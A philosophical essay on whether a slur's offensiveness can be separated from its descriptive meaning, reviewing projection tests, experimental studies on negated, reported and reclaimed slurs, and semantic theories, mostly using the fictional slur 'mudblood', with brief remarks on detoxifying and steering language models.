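# Can offensiveness be separated from meaning? Slurs, thick terms, and the limits of detoxifying, rewriting and steering language models

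## What it means to separate offence from meaning

A slur is a word that denigrates people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion, nationality or gender. Some philosophers of language think a slur's offensiveness comes from its meaning, and others think meaning has nothing to do with it. The dispute also matters in practice, because engineers who build AI language models try to keep offensive content out of the text that goes into and comes out of a model, ideally without losing information.

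Three sentences show what is at issue:

1. Hermione is a mudblood.
2. Hermione is muggle-born.
3. Muggle-borns are inferior to other wizards.

"Mudblood" comes from the Harry Potter novels, where it is a vicious insult for wizards whose parents are not wizards. "Muggle-born" is the polite word for the same people. Sentences 1 and 2 seem to report the same fact, but only someone who utters sentence 1 insults Hermione. Replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" therefore seems to remove the insult. Sentence 3 has no offensive word to replace, since "inferior" is an ordinary word, but anyone who asserts the sentence insults every muggle-born wizard through the claim itself.

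Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, use the invented word because they think that even printing a real slur is hurtful. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, puts real slurs back into the same examples, arguing that people more easily misjudge how a sentence sounds when the slur is fictional. That worry is fair, and Stojnić and Lepore themselves invite readers to check each example silently against a slur they know.

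According to Stojnić and Lepore, philosophers wrote little about slurs before this century because nearly everyone assumed that slurs offend through their meaning. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, found that "slur" became the general name for a kind of word only in the 1960s. Before that, it meant a disparaging remark. In one collection of newspapers and magazines, the phrase "racial slur" appeared 17 times before 1960 and 2,015 times in the 1980s.

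### The basic terms

A proposition is the claim about the world that a speaker makes by asserting a sentence, and it determines when the sentence is true. Philosophers also call it the sentence's truth-conditional content. Sentence 2 is true exactly when Hermione is a witch with non-wizard parents. Many philosophers hold that sentence 1 is true under the same condition, and they call "muggle-born" the neutral counterpart of "mudblood" because it refers to the same group without insulting them.

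In *Busting The Ghost Of Neutral Counterparts*, Foster (2023) doubts that slurs have exact counterparts, and compares them to "chick flick" and its apparent counterpart, "romantic comedy". People mostly apply the two labels to the same films, but many called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a chick flick because women led the cast, and presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Bigots similarly exempt some members of a group from a slur, as in "He's muggle-born, but he's no mudblood". Foster found remarks of this form online, with real slurs in them. If Foster is right, sentences 1 and 2 report heavily overlapping but slightly different facts, and swapping the words changes a little of the information along with the insult. Jeshion could reply that a slur in its basic use picks out all and only the members of the group, and that exception-making uses are later extensions of that one.

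A speaker uses a word to talk about what it refers to, and mentions it to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions it. Someone who says that "mudblood" has eight letters is not calling anyone a mudblood. The neutral counterpart, "muggle-born", cannot replace the slur in that sentence, because it has ten letters and the sentence would become false. Speakers can also use and mention a word at the same time. If a witness writes that Draco, a bigoted schoolmate of Hermione's, complained of a school "full of mudbloods", the witness reports both the complaint and Draco's choice of words.

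Words other than slurs also seem to describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams called terms such as "cruel" and "generous", which do both, "thick", and terms such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate with little description, are called "thin". *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that someone who calls an act selfish is committed to the claim that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's, while calling it bad commits the speaker to almost nothing about what happened. On Nunberg's account, "slur" is itself a thick term, because it describes a word as disparaging and also condemns the disparagement as a matter of civic concern. This is why few people would call "stinkpotters", sailors' disparaging word for the owners of motorboats, a slur.

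One question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is whether the evaluation is part of what a thick term conventionally means or only a regular feature of how people use it. Nearly the same question arises about slurs, but philosophers have not agreed that the two kinds of word deserve the same answer. Allan Gibbard suggested that racial epithets may sometimes work like thick terms, so that a non-racist could hear in a bigot's remark a truth "objectionably couched". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes this suggestion as controversial. One obvious difference is that English usually has a polite word for a group that a slur targets, but it has no everyday word for cruelty that leaves out the condemnation.

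Separability is the claim that someone can remove the evaluation or the offence and leave the descriptive content intact. The step from sentence 1 to sentence 2 looks like an example, but how good an example it is depends on what the step removes.

### Derogation, offence and moral wrong

People use "offensive" for at least three things. Derogation is the act of attacking a target with a slur. Offence is the actual or likely reaction of hearers. The moral wrong of an utterance depends on whether the speaker deserves blame for it.

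Jeshion uses a thought experiment to distinguish derogation from offence. Two friends share a prejudice against a group and a slur for its members. One of them says the slur to the face of a man who barely understands the language, has never heard the word, and will never meet anyone who has any associations with it. The other friend is the only witness. No one takes offence and no one ever will, yet the speaker has plainly derogated the man.

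*The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs* (Liu, 2021) reports that a police officer lost their job for calling the Boston Red Sox player Carl Crawford "Monday", a covert slur for Black people in local slang. Speakers adopt a code like this so that they can derogate a group without outsiders noticing. The word is derogatory from the start, and it causes more offence as more people learn the code.

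Offence without derogation is easier to find. A man who tells a woman passing in the street that she is beautiful may well offend her, even though his words are praise. Liu adds the name "Falklands", which offends many Argentinians, who call the islands the Malvinas, but does not derogate the islands. A teacher who quotes a slur to explain it can also upset students without derogating anyone. Liu explains the difference with a distinction from speech act theory. Derogating, like promising, is something a speaker does *in* speaking, whether or not the hearer cares. Offending, like frightening, is an effect the speaker has on someone *by* speaking.

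Liu holds that a slur can offend whatever the speaker intends, but that the speaker's intention at least sometimes determines whether the utterance derogates. Other philosophers treat derogatory force, like offence, as independent of the speaker's attitudes. The two sides therefore disagree about whether someone who says with real warmth, "I love mudbloods, they're my favourite wizards," has derogated anyone, though both sides agree that the remark would offend.

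Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* distinguishes actual, rational and warranted offence. Actual offence is what a hearer takes, rational offence is what the hearer's evidence supports, and warranted offence is what is morally justified. If a newcomer calls Hermione a "mudblood", having picked the word up from bad company and believing it to be the ordinary one, she is rational to take offence. Once she learns of the mistake, though, her offence seems in a sense to have been unwarranted. An utterance can also warrant offence that nobody takes, because all the hearers share the prejudice. Bolinger also ranks the grounds of offence. A child who tries out a swear word at dinner breaks a taboo, which warrants only shallow offence. Deep offence comes from a word's association with abhorrent attitudes or practices.

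Bolinger's warranted offence already includes a moral judgement. Jeshion keeps moral judgement separate from derogation, so saying that a speaker derogated someone does not yet condemn the speaker. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, likewise considers the offensive effect first and assesses it morally afterwards. This order allows for a novelist or an activist who needs a slur's offensive effect for a decent purpose. It also allows for sentence 3, which a speaker could say calmly to an audience that agrees, and which might do more damage than a slur blurted out in ignorance.

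This affects how we should measure success at removing harm. A count of upset hearers measures actual offence, so it would miss "Monday" while the code stayed secret, and it would count against the teacher.

### Four tests

Philosophers test what a word contributes by changing the sentence around it and seeing what remains. In debates about slurs, they mostly use four such changes.

The first test is substitution, which replaces the slur with its neutral counterpart and keeps everything else the same, so whatever disappears must have come from the slur. Between sentences 1 and 2, the insult disappears and the proposition seems to stay. The test is only as good as the pair of words, which is why Foster's doubt matters. It also doesn't show what kind of thing has disappeared. Lepore compares "John is tall and fast" with "John is tall but fast". These are true in the same circumstances, yet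 "but" adds a contrast as part of its meaning. So a word can differ in meaning from its neutral counterpart even if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true.

Embedding a sentence means putting it under "not" or "if", inside a question, or after "Draco said that". Projection is the survival of a piece of meaning, or of offence, under embedding. Ordinary descriptive content does not survive as a commitment of the speaker. *Inflammatory Content* (Hom 2025) gives a control case in which a person who says "Baldwin is not a Ukrainian", or asks whether he is one, has not committed to his being one. Presuppositions can project. Both "John quit smoking" and "John has not quit smoking" take for granted that John used to smoke. However, a person who says "If John used to smoke, then he quit smoking" does not take this for granted.

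The negation of sentence 3, "Muggle-borns are not inferior to other wizards", defends muggle-borns, as Hom's control case would suggest. But "Hermione is not a mudblood" doesn't defend anyone, and most writers on slurs find it about as offensive as sentence 1.

In the cancellation test, the speaker adds a denial, such as "but I do not mean that muggle-borns are inferior". Two questions are easily confused here, whether the speaker has said something incoherent and whether the insult has gone. Denying part of a word's strict meaning produces nonsense, as when someone says that a period lasted two weeks but not a fortnight. Denying something merely suggested is coherent, as in "Some of the guests left; in fact, all of them did", which withdraws the suggestion that a few stayed. Stojnić and Lepore judge that with a slur the denial is coherent but the insult remains. Hom considers a similar sentence,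 in which a reformed bigot professes nothing but respect for the group, and reads it as a sign that the speaker has not mastered the word. Because specialists disagree about the observation itself, the test cannot settle much alone.

Putting a word in quotation marks normally suspends its meaning. Someone who says that "Italian" has seven letters isn't describing any Italian, and someone who writes "ouch" in quotation marks isn't expressing pain. If a slur's offence came only from its meaning, quoting the slur should remove the offence, and any offence left over would need another source. Jeshion accepts this reasoning up to a point. A theory can use meaning to explain how speakers derogate and something else, such as a broken taboo or a stereotype the word calls to mind, to explain why a quoted slur still upsets people. On that view, we can learn about offence from quoted slurs, but rather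 little about derogation.

Nunberg objects that most of the scholars who judge these test sentences neither use slurs nor spend time with people who do, so they are guessing how other people talk. He also reports that counterexamples to the neat patterns are easy to find in actual speech. The tests still constrain the argument, because each one comes with control sentences on which nearly everyone agrees, but their results deserve less confidence for slurs than for "fortnight".

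### Language models

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("mudblood" might become "mud" and "blood"), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train the program on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They usually then train it on examples and ratings of good answers. When the finished model runs, it converts each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in each successive layer. These intermediate numbers are its internal activations. No one needs to label which part of the behaviour of "mudblood" is reference and which part is insult. The model learns to handle both from the patterns in which the word occurs.

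Engineers intervene at several places in this process. In scoring, a classifier estimates how rude, hateful or abusive a text is, and engineers filter out or discourage text with a high toxicity score. In rewriting, a person or a program replaces a toxic sentence with a milder one that is meant to keep its content. In activation steering, engineers add a vector (another list of numbers) to the model's internal activations as it runs, to push its output towards or away from some trait.

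Each method assumes that we can remove something harmful and keep something worth keeping. In sentence 1, the harmful part is clearly the insult, and the part worth keeping is the fact about Hermione's parents. In sentence 3, removing the insult also removes the claim, and it is not obvious what claim should replace it in the milder version.

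## How the offence of a slur behaves when it is negated, reported, quoted or reclaimed

If the insult in "Hermione is a mudblood" worked like ordinary meaning, a speaker could cancel it with "not" or attribute it to someone else with "Draco said that". The table compares the slur with an ordinary word in six settings.

| Setting | With the slur | With an ordinary word | What happens to the ordinary content |
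|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hermione is not a mudblood. | Mary is not Italian. | The speaker denies it. |
| Question | Is Hermione a mudblood? | Is Mary Italian? | The speaker leaves it open. |
| Conditional | If Hermione is a mudblood, her parents aren't wizards. | If Mary is Italian, she can vote in Italy. | The speaker only supposes it. |
| Indirect report | Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood. | Draco said that Mary is Italian. | The speaker attributes it to Draco. |
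| Direct quotation | Draco said, "Hermione is a mudblood." | Draco said, "Mary is Italian." | The speaker attributes the exact words to Draco. |
| Bare display | "mudblood" | "Italian" | The speaker makes no claim about anyone. |

Most philosophers who write about slurs think the slur still offends in the first three rows, but they disagree about the rest. *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs* (Cepollaro and Zeman, 2020) reports that most scholars think quotation marks can block a slur's derogatory force, while a minority hold that pronouncing the word is enough to offend.

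Negating a slur does little to remove its offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an explanation drawn from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Someone who says "Hermione is not a mudblood; her parents are wizards!" rejects a claim about Hermione but leaves the contempt for muggle-borns untouched. General insults are different because they don't target a group. "Steve is not a bastard" insults nobody, and a manager can suppose that a new employee is a bastard and then add that maybe he'll be nice.

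### Hyperprojectivity

Stojnić and Lepore argue against explaining a slur's offence as a presupposition. On that explanation, "mudblood" might presuppose that muggle-borns are inferior, as "John stopped smoking" presupposes that he once smoked. Presuppositions can project too, but Stojnić and Lepore reply that the offence persists even in settings that normally stop presuppositions from projecting.

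A conditional doesn't carry a presupposition that its "if" part already states, and linguists call this filtering. So "If muggle-borns are inferior on account of being muggle-born, then Hermione is a mudblood" shouldn't commit the speaker to anything about muggle-borns, but Stojnić and Lepore judge that it still offends. Speech reports can also block presuppositions, so linguists call verbs such as "say" plugs. For example, a speaker can acceptably say "Mary said that John stopped smoking, but he never smoked." However, "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood, but I don't think muggle-borns are despicable" is still offensive.

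Stojnić and Lepore turn last to sentences that quote a word to explain it. Someone who says "'Vous' means vous" isn't being polite to anyone, although "vous" is the polite French word for "you". They think "'Mudblood' means mudblood" is still offensive, although by the same reasoning it should be harmless. They use the term hyperprojectivity for the way offence survives in settings that stop ordinary meaning. They argue that the offence even spreads to unrelated words that sound like slurs.

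Cepollaro and Zeman trace the term "hyperprojective" to Camp, who thinks that slurs derogate through their meaning. So a philosopher can accept that slurs are hyperprojective without accepting Stojnić and Lepore's explanation.

### Experiments on embedded slurs

Carrus and Panzeri (2016), in *Slurs and Negation*, tested some of these judgements on 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated 32 single words from 1 (not at all offensive) to 7 (extremely offensive). Eight of the words were slurs, eight were their neutral counterparts, eight were general insults such as "idiot", and eight were harmless words such as "student". The students then imagined overhearing strangers use the words in questions, conditionals, reports and denials, and rated how offensive each speaker had been. These were the mean ratings:

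| Setting | Slurs | General insults |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| Question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Conditional | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| Indirect report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| Negation | 3.05 | 2.19 |

The results matched philosophers' expectations for questions and conditionals, but not for negation. Negated slurs kept 57% of the offensiveness of the slurs alone (2.05 of 3.61 points above the scale's minimum of 1), whereas negated insults kept only 32%, so Carrus and Panzeri's conclusion that negation almost nullifies a slur's offensiveness seems too strong. The percentages are rough, because the students rated words in the first row and speakers in the others. But negation also scored well below questions and conditionals, where the students rated speakers too, so the drop still needs explaining.

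Carrus and Panzeri suspected that some students had heard the negation as an objection to the word (metalinguistic negation), as in "Hermione isn't a mudblood, she's muggle-born." In a second study, 100 students wrote continuations for negated sentences. When the sentence contained a slur, 33% of the continuations (22% to 49%, depending on the slur) did not deny that the person belonged to the group, and typically corrected or criticised the word instead.

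Metalinguistic negation could explain most of the drop, but only if correcting someone's word choice causes no offence at all. If a third of the students in the first study heard the negation as metalinguistic and gave the lowest possible rating, while the others rated the speaker as they would for a conditional, the mean would be about 3.2, close to the actual 3.05. The instructions may have inflated the 33%, though, because one of the sample continuations was metalinguistic ("It is not raining in Milan, it is pouring down").

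The evidence on reports is more consistent. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi found in *How bad is it to report a slur?* (2019) that reporting a slur makes it less offensive but doesn't remove the offence. They had described the design in *That's what he said* (2018). Italian participants rated the offensiveness of single words, sentences of the form "Peter is a jerk", and reports of such sentences online, on a scale from 1 to 7.

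Participants rated slurs as more offensive than general insults when the words stood alone but, unexpectedly, rated calling someone a slur as less offensive than calling them an insult. The researchers suggest that this is because a slur in a sentence also gives information about the person's group, while "jerk" expresses little besides an evaluation. If they are right, hearers give the speaker some credit for the descriptive part of the sentence, which a neutral term like "muggle-born" would also have conveyed.

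In a follow-up, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared plain assertions with three ways of reporting them:

- direct speech (Draco said: "Hermione is a mudblood")
- mixed quotation (Draco said that Hermione is "a mudblood")
- indirect speech (Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood)

All three reduced the offence without removing it. Indirect speech was more offensive than direct speech for slurs, but not for general insults. The researchers hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from the slur.

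These results are hard to explain with an all-or-nothing rule, whether the rule is that reports never protect the speaker or that the offence belongs to Draco alone. Reporting his words reduces the offence, but some of it stays with the person reporting them.

The ratings also depend on who gives them. Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2019), in *On the descriptive and expressive function of derogatory Group Labels*, ran an experiment with invented words. Derogatory labels pointed to group membership about as well as neutral labels did, and they were more offensive than general insults. But participants prejudiced against the target groups thought the labels less offensive, and therefore more acceptable. This could matter for Carrus and Panzeri's results on negation, because their students came mostly from northern Italy and one of the eight slurs was a word for southern Italians.

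### Effects on people who see a slur

Ratings can only capture offence that people notice. *Not "just words"* (Fasoli, Paladino and colleagues, 2015) tested whether seeing a slur changes how people think about its targets. In the first experiment, 93 heterosexual Italian students wrote down what they associated with a slur for gay men, a neutral word for gay men, or a general insult. They then picked words they associated with homosexuals and with heterosexuals from a list of ten human-related words (such as "citizen") and ten animal-related words (such as "paw"). Human-related words made up 52% of the words chosen for homosexuals after the slur, compared with 64% after the neutral word and 63% after the insult. The choices for heterosexuals did not differ significantly.

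In the second experiment, 60 heterosexual participants in Australia judged whether the number of circles on a screen was odd or even. Before each set of circles, one of the three kinds of word flashed for 13 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to be aware of it. Once again, those shown the slur chose a smaller share of human-related words for homosexuals. Participants also placed two chairs for a conversation with a gay student, who did not exist. On average they left 108 cm between the chairs after the slur, 98 cm after the insult and 100 cm after the neutral word.

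The seating result is weak. The slur's effect differed significantly from the insult's (p = 0.04) but not from the neutral word's (p = 0.13), which is the comparison that matters for replacing a slur with its neutral counterpart. Each group had only 20 people, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment. The result about human-related words is better supported, since it appeared in two countries and against both comparison words. If that result is correct, a slur can harm its targets even when no one has applied it to anybody and the person affected has not noticed it.

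*The words of (non-) humanity*, a study of 207 women, found that participants who were the target of sexist slurs came to see themselves as less human and more like objects, especially when the slurs likened them to animals. In the experiments in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023), participants who read descriptions of an unfamiliar group as animals became more willing to endorse harming it. They expected its members to have more undesirable emotions and fewer desirable ones, but did not see them as less capable of uniquely human emotions.

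I think it is unlikely that Fasoli and colleagues were measuring only dislike, because their human-related and animal-related words were equally pleasant in the first experiment, and the second included pleasant and unpleasant words of both kinds.

### Differences in strength

Slurs vary greatly in offensiveness, even when they target the same group. Stojnić and Lepore give the many slurs for women as an example. They also observe that the Oxford English Dictionary defines nearly every slur the same way, by naming the group and adding that the word is offensive or derogatory. A reader could not tell from such entries which of two slurs is worse.

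Fluent speakers can disagree about that as well, even when both sides understand the words. This would be strange if strength were simply a matter of definition. If two people disagreed about whether a fortnight is longer than a week, at least one of them wouldn't know what "fortnight" means. A word can also become more offensive over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a term for Black people that was once a neutral classification and is now highly offensive.

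In *Not All Slurs Are Equal* (2016), Popa-Wyatt argues that the variation in how offensive slurs are is a problem for the usual definition of slurs as words that convey contempt for a group. If every slur conveyed the same contempt, we would need another explanation of why some are so much worse. As classes of words, though, slurs and sex-related words were the two that raters in most samples found particularly taboo or offensive in *Taboo language across the globe* (2024), a study by many laboratories.

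### Reclamation

Suppose Hermione tells a muggle-born friend, "We mudbloods should stick together." She is expressing solidarity, even though the slur is in a plain assertion, without negation or quotation marks. Draco could not express solidarity by telling the two of them, "You mudbloods should stick together."

Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, studied this difference by asking gay men to recall times when someone had applied a homophobic slur to them and to rate how negative the word had felt, from 1 to 7. In the first study, 158 men each described one episode, and in the second, 99 men each described all three kinds of episode.

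| Who used the slur | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 3.58 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.04 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 6.30 |

The men also felt more powerful when they had used the word for themselves, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in negativity. But the studies don't isolate the effect of the speaker's identity. In the first study, coders classified 85% of the episodes with heterosexual speakers as blatant stigmatisation, compared with 28% of those with other gay speakers, so the heterosexual speakers may have seemed worse largely because they were more often hostile. The second study also left out anyone who had not experienced all three kinds of episode, which probably excluded many men who dislike reclaimed slurs. Even among the men who remained, the reclaimed uses scored near the middle of the scale, so the word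 had not become clearly positive.

Philosophers disagree about what changes when a group reclaims a slur. One proposal is that the word gains a new meaning alongside the old one, much as "mouth" can refer to part of a face or part of a river. This happens only if enough people adopt the new use. On this proposal, it is also unclear why Draco can't use the friendly meaning of "mudblood", since anyone can normally use any meaning of a word.

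Cepollaro and Zeman explain that Jeshion, who favours the new-meaning view, answers by distinguishing two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the new meaning involves pride in belonging to the group, and members encourage outsiders to adopt it. In insular reclamation, the word mainly expresses camaraderie between members, and outsiders may not use it because they would be claiming a bond that does not exist.

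The philosopher Claudia Bianchi thinks reclamation starts as an echo. Hermione repeats the bigots' word to reject their attitude, much as someone caught in a storm might say "Lovely weather." This can work on a single occasion, before the word has any new meaning. Bianchi's view also suggests why Draco would fail, since his listeners have little reason to think he is rejecting the attitude. Jeshion objects that echoing cannot explain both pride and insular reclamation. But the two views are partly compatible, because a word can eventually gain a new meaning if enough people repeat the echo.

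Other accounts focus on the social situation. Leopold Hess argues that derogatory uses of a slur belong to a practice of bigotry, while reclaimed uses belong to a different practice, which outsiders cannot start and even members can get wrong. Popa-Wyatt holds that a slur normally assigns the speaker a dominant role and the target a subordinate one. When Hermione, who is muggle-born, uses the slur for muggle-borns, she doesn't fit the dominant role, so her use misfires. If enough muggle-borns repeat the misfire, they can create a new speech act that gives them power. Allan argues in *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* that no word is a slur in itself, because only the context determines whether an utterance disparages anyone.

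Reclaiming a slur might also affect people outside the group it targets. *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026) reports three experiments, with 489, 242 and 181 participants, in which hearing reclaimed homophobic language desensitised members of the majority. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, specifies that some heterosexual listeners became less sensitive to standard hate speech. A reclaimed slur could therefore comfort the people who use it while making its hostile use seem more normal to others.

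### The facts to be explained

A theory of slurs has to account for at least the following:

- A slur in a question or a conditional offends almost as much as the slur alone.
- Negation, reports and quotation marks reduce the offence by different amounts, but usually leave some of it.
- Negation weakens general insults more than it weakens slurs.
- Slurs for the same group differ in strength, and fluent speakers can disagree about which is worse.
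- Members of the target group can sometimes use a slur in solidarity when outsiders cannot.
- Seeing a slur may change how people think of its targets, even if they don't notice the word.

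## The view that derogation is part of what a slur says

The most direct explanation of why "Hermione is a mudblood" insults Hermione is that the speaker makes an insulting claim about her, as they would by saying she is inferior to other wizards. On this view, the insult is part of the proposition, so "Hermione is a mudblood" and "Hermione is muggle-born" do not state the same fact.

Christopher Hom developed the best-known version in 2008. He proposed that a slur means *ought to be subject to certain discriminatory practices because of having certain negative traits, all because of belonging to the group*. "Mudblood", for example, might mean *ought to be kept out of schools of magic because of being weak and dishonest, all because of being muggle-born*.

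The practices and traits come from the racist institution behind the word, not from the speaker's choice. Hom models this institution as an ideology together with a set of practices. A speaker can therefore ascribe the property without knowing what it is. Hom compares slurs to "water", which people can use competently while knowing almost no chemistry, but concedes that extending this idea from natural substances to slurs needs a substantial argument. If the idea does extend, it explains how a newcomer who takes "mudblood" for the ordinary word can still say something insulting. It also allows slurs to differ in strength, since a history of slavery and lynching would give a word a worse content than a history of teasing would.

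### Why no one is a mudblood

In 2013, Hom and Robert May proposed a simpler meaning for "mudblood": *ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because of being muggle-born*. They posit a silent operator, PEJ, that turns any neutral word for a group into a pejorative one, so "mudblood" means PEJ(muggle-born).

Cepollaro and Thommen (2019), in *What's wrong with truth-conditional accounts of slurs*, stress that this is more than "muggle-born and deserving of condemnation". A muggle-born wizard who committed a murder would fit that description but not Hom and May's, because the wizard deserves condemnation for the murder and not for having non-wizard parents.

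Hom and May then add a moral premise:

1. Someone is a mudblood only if they ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because of being muggle-born.
2. No one ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because of being muggle-born.
3. Therefore, no one is a mudblood.

This conclusion is called null extension, because a word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and here the set is empty. On this view, "Hermione is a mudblood" is false, and "Hermione is not a mudblood" is true. Hom compares believing that members of a group are what the slur calls them to believing that white horses are unicorns.

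Null extension is attractive mainly because it implies that bigots are wrong about the world. If "mudblood" and "muggle-born" refer to the same people, as many philosophers think, then "All muggle-borns are mudbloods" is necessarily true. Hom also appeals to a 1963 interview in which the writer James Baldwin denied that a slur for Black people applied to him and added, "I am a man." If the slur refers to Black people, Baldwin's denial was false.

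Hom's opponents can answer that Baldwin was rejecting the word itself (metalinguistic negation). But Baldwin also told white people that if they thought he was one, it meant they needed him to be one. Hom replies that the metalinguistic reading fails for this remark, since Baldwin was not telling them that they needed a word.

Cepollaro and Thommen defend the metalinguistic answer for negation. They argue that "Hermione is not a mudblood" has a harmless reading only when the speaker is rejecting the word. To test this, they use constructions that can't be used to reject a word. Someone can say "They're not married, they're joined in holy matrimony" to reject the word "married", but "They're joined in holy matrimony without being married" makes no sense. "It's false that" and the prefix "non-" can't be used to reject a word either. On Hom and May's account, "Hermione is muggle-born without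 being a mudblood" should be as sensible as "Silver is a white horse without being a unicorn", but Cepollaro and Thommen find sentences like the one about Hermione odd.

Their tests don't apply to Baldwin's conditional, so each side has a sentence it struggles to explain. In *The Truth about Slurs*, Jeshion (2024) defends the view that slurs and their neutral counterparts refer to the same people, even though this view implies that there are mudbloods. Jeshion also argues that null-extension theories cannot meet a condition on compositionality, the way sentences get their meanings from their parts.

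Null extension also gives odd results when someone uses a slur to report an ordinary fact. Suppose fifty muggle-borns start at the school, and Draco says, "No mudbloods enrolled this year." His statement would be true, because "mudblood" would apply to no one, but most listeners would say he was wrong about the enrolment. Hom and May, who have likened slurs to terms from fiction, could reply that listeners are judging the statement within the bigots' story, just as a parent can point to a new bicycle to correct a child who says that Santa brought nothing this year.

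### Slurs as licences to infer

Inferentialists explain the meaning of a word through the reasoning it permits. In 1973, Michael Dummett gave two rules for a French slur for Germans from the First World War. For "mudblood", they would be:

- **Application:** from "x is muggle-born", infer "x is a mudblood".
- **Consequence:** from "x is a mudblood", infer "x is inferior". (Dummett's consequence was "x is cruel".)

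The rules for "and" are in harmony, because a speaker needs both p and q to assert "p and q" and can infer only p and q from it. The slur's rules aren't, because together they let a speaker infer "inferior" from "muggle-born", which the rest of the language doesn't permit.

Robert Brandom adds that people in a conversation keep track of what each speaker is committed to. Someone who calls Hermione a mudblood is committed to her being inferior, even if they have never thought about it, and licenses listeners to repeat the claim.

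Dummett's rules handle negation rather well. By the application rule, if Hermione is not a mudblood then she is not muggle-born, which is how people would normally understand "Hermione is not a mudblood; her parents are wizards." The sentence may still offend because a speaker who reasons this way relies on a bigoted rule, even without calling anyone inferior.

Timothy Williamson raised two objections, which he summarised for the symposium *Cognition and Interpretation* (Institute of Philosophy, Zagreb, 2003). The first is that people without the prejudice understand the slur perfectly well, even though they aren't disposed to reason from "German" to "cruel". They find it offensive because they understand it.

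The second objection is about reference. Williamson holds that a word refers to whatever would make its rules lead only from truths to truths. "Mudblood" would then have to apply to every muggle-born and only to inferior people. Since muggle-borns aren't inferior, no group fits. Even if they were inferior, the rules wouldn't settle whether the word also applied to other inferior people.

Recanati answers the first objection by denying that understanding a word is enough for having the concept it expresses. Mühlebach (2021) gives a fuller defence in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*, arguing that understanding a slur means knowing which inferences the community that uses it treats as correct, and that using it means endorsing them. A person can therefore understand a slur without endorsing those inferences, just as they can know the rules of a game and refuse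 to play. This seems a good answer to Williamson, although it makes meaning depend on a community's norms instead of each speaker's dispositions.

To answer the second objection, Mühlebach changes the application rule. People who use a word that everyone recognises as a slur already believe the insulting claim when they apply the word. The rule should therefore start from "x is muggle-born and x is inferior". This restores harmony and settles the reference, since the word now applies to no one. Hom and May also conclude that slurs have null extension, but by a different argument.

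Mühlebach thinks Dummett's mismatched rules fit words that speakers wrongly take to be neutral, such as a dated English word for Chinese men. Many speakers stopped using that word after critics made its demeaning implications explicit.

But the new rule loses the advantage with negation. Only someone who thinks all muggle-borns are inferior can now infer from "Hermione is not a mudblood" that she isn't muggle-born. For everyone else, the sentence is true whoever her parents are, and it is again unclear why saying it should offend.

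### Why the negated sentence still offends

If a slur ascribes a bad property, negating it should withdraw the insult. But in Carrus and Panzeri's study, slurs kept about half of their offensiveness when negated and nearly all of it in questions.

Hom and May reply that derogation and offence have different sources. On their account, a speaker derogates someone by saying that they have the bad property, so a question or a denial derogates no one. Either can still offend through a conversational implicature, something the speaker suggests without saying. If John asks Mary whether she ever speaks to angels, she will gather that he believes in angels. Similarly, someone who asks whether Hermione is a mudblood suggests that there are mudbloods, and therefore that some people deserve condemnation for being muggle-born.

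This explains one of Carrus and Panzeri's results, that a negated slur offends more than a negated "idiot", because suggesting that idiots exist is harmless. But a denial should suggest that mudbloods exist about as strongly as a question does, and the students rated denials much less offensive than questions. Hom and May could attribute that gap to metalinguistic negation.

Cepollaro and Thommen test the explanation that a slur offends only by suggesting that the word applies to someone. Their example uses "fangs", a slur for vampires in the television series *True Blood*. Suppose Mary reassures a nervous friend by saying, "Don't worry! There are no fangs! They don't exist." She can't be suggesting that fangs exist, but she still seems to express contempt for vampires, even if she says that fangs could not possibly exist. As Jeshion warns, judgements about fictional slurs may be less reliable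 than judgements about real ones. Still, the explanation has difficulty accounting for this example.

Hom has since offered another explanation, which doesn't depend on that suggestion. To understand "Hermione is not a mudblood", a listener has to sort people into mudbloods and others, which means briefly thinking as a bigot does. The speaker also implies that sorting people this way is appropriate. The negation doesn't undo either effect. Hom adds that some speakers hide slurs in questions, quotations or song lyrics so that they can insult people and deny it later. Listeners who know this will be suspicious even of innocent cases.

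Hom's explanation has trouble with paraphrases. If "mudblood" means *ought to be the target of negative moral evaluation because of being muggle-born*, then that paraphrase should make listeners sort people in the same way as the slur. Yet denying that Hermione fits the paraphrase sounds like a defence of her, while denying that she is a mudblood does not. Hom could return to the 2008 meaning, which includes vivid stereotypes, and say that listeners are disturbed by these stereotypes, which the paraphrase leaves out. That is plausible, since "Hermione isn't a filthy thief who should be thrown out of school for having muggle parents" is unpleasant too. But Hom and May's simpler meaning contains no stereotypes, so it can't explain the difference.

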